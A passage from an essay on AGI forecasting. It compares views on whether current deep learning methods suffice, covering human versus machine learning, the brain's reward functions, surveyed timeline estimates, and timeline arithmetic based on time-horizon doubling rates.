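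Karpathy answers that animals don't learn everything from experience either, since evolution has already supplied much of what they would otherwise have to learn. This is a good objection to step 3, because a system that starts with nothing would have to make up for hundreds of millions of years of selection. It doesn't affect step 1. If Sutton's approach worked, though, it would provide a far more independent second example than a language model could.

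Sutskever agrees that pretraining is meant to stand in for both evolution and childhood, but he doesn't think it matches either. An evolved head start could explain why people learn to see and move so well, since their ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. It is less likely to explain why people also learn mathematics and programming more reliably, and from fewer examples, than models do, because those skills are so recent. He concludes that human learning probably rests on some fundamental principle that AI lacks, rather than on a complicated set of inherited assumptions.

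The argument isn't conclusive, because mathematics may reuse much older abilities for language, space and planning. Sutskever treats human learning as proof that better machine learning is possible, which suggests that current systems lack some principle. He says he has ideas about the principle but can't discuss them publicly. He also allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce.

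### Are the brain's reward functions the missing part?

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who heads Convergent Research, says in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone* that he suspects AI researchers have paid too little attention to the goals that guide the brain's learning. Developers usually give a network one simple goal, such as predicting the next token. Evolution may have given different parts of the brain many specific goals and switched them on at different ages, which would amount to a built-in curriculum.

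It is hard to see how evolution could reward the right things in a world it never encountered. Marblestone finds a possible answer in the work of Steven Byrnes, whose objections to copying evolution came up earlier. Byrnes divides the brain into a Steering Subsystem, with innate responses, and a Learning Subsystem, which builds a model of the world. Their connection works roughly like this:

1. A small, dark thing scuttles toward you, and an innate circuit makes you flinch.
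2. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from whatever you perceived or thought just before it.
3. This predictor has access to learned concepts, including the concept of a spider.
4. When somebody later says there is a spider on your back, the concept alone sets off the response.

Evolution had to supply only a crude detector and a response, and learning extended them to situations no ancestor faced. Innate feelings about status or friendship could become connected to modern people and jobs in the same way.

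Marblestone calls this a hunch and says nobody knows which learning method the brain uses. If he is right, engineers are missing a long list of specific goals. They might read it from the brain, given much better neuroscience, or put much effort into finding substitutes. The single principle Sutskever suggests would be a much smaller discovery, and one good research group might make it. Both ideas could be partly true, since Sutskever also thinks evolution built in emotions that help people judge how well they are doing. He mentions a man who could still solve puzzles after losing his emotions to brain damage, but who needed hours to choose his socks.

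### Has anyone found the route?

Sarma and colleagues think this may be the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They divide it into whether AI will keep improving as developers use more computation and data, and whether those improvements will be enough for general intelligence. The main positions lead to very different dates for AGI.

| Position | View of current methods | Implied date of AGI |
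|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Enough, with gradual improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Moderate advocates of a paradigm shift | A sound basis, but specific new architectures are needed | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Skeptical advocates of a paradigm shift | Deep learning has fundamental limits | 2050s or later |

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is their main example of someone in the first group. In January 2026 he predicted that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He expects systems that are good at programming and research to help build their successors. Anthropic benefits if investors believe him, though that doesn't make him wrong.

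LeCun told Alliancy in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He proposes a system that learns by observing the world and predicts abstract features of what will happen rather than the next word. Rejecting language models doesn't commit him to a distant date for human-level AI. In 2024 he said it would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

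Sutskever and Karpathy are somewhere in between. Sutskever said in 2025 that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that AI had therefore returned to an "age of research". Karpathy thought the remaining problems were solvable and would take about a decade. He described that figure as an intuition from roughly fifteen years of watching predictions succeed and fail.

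In a survey of a wider group for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey came before the results described here. The question was also about scaling, whereas developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning as well. Someone could doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI but still expect gradual changes of this kind to succeed.

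*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). The experts' median chance of AGI arriving before 2100 was 80%, so the typical expert apparently gave it only about half that, 40%, by 2050. The definition was demanding, since the system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The survey also took place months before Astra's release, and the institute has said elsewhere that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating AI progress.

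These dates are surprisingly late compared with Alexander's account of the debate. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that estimates now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that the later dates come mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. He also argues that AI had needed no paradigm shift by 2026, since it had kept improving along fairly predictable lines. That supports the view that improvement will continue, but it is weaker evidence on the second question, whether the improvement leads all the way to AGI.

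Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, if researchers can tell whether the resulting models handle really new problems. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that current methods are enough. A fall in performance on unfamiliar combinations of rules, like the one Ning found in Opus 5, would be evidence against that view.

### How the answer changes the estimate

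If current methods are enough, the search for a route is essentially over, and the remaining task is to extrapolate from current progress. Suppose AGI requires a time horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, and the horizon in May 2026 was 16 hours. The horizon would have to double seven times. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, that would take until the middle of 2030. At four months, the rate Anthropic gives in *When AI builds itself*, it would take until about September 2028. Both dates depend on the 16-hour figure, which is at the limit of what METR can measure, and on the assumption that a system that completes year-long tasks half the time would be an AGI.

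If AGI still needs one or more new ideas, the main uncertainty is how long it will take to find them. Karpathy says he has seen two or three major shifts in about fifteen years, or roughly one every six years. At that rate, AGI would arrive around 2032 if it needed one more shift and around 2044 if it needed three. But nobody knows how many shifts AGI needs, and a major shift might not supply the right idea.

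Testing the missing idea could take little computation. Sutskever points out that the researchers who introduced the Transformer used no more than 64 graphics chips for any experiment, so a shortage of computation may not be holding researchers back. AI systems may also help to find the idea. Sarma and colleagues describe an opposing view that current systems can't make the conceptual leap needed to invent their own replacements.

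If deep learning itself is the wrong path, forecasters have almost nothing to extrapolate. They would have to return to estimates based on evolution and past research projects, with all the problems of those estimates.

Most people are unsure whether current methods are enough for AGI, and their forecasts depend heavily on how likely they think that is. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2036 is 80% if current methods are enough and 20% if they aren't. Someone who is 75% confident in current methods should forecast 65%, while someone who is 25% confident should forecast 35%. Their forecasts would differ by 30 percentage points even if they agreed about every benchmark result.
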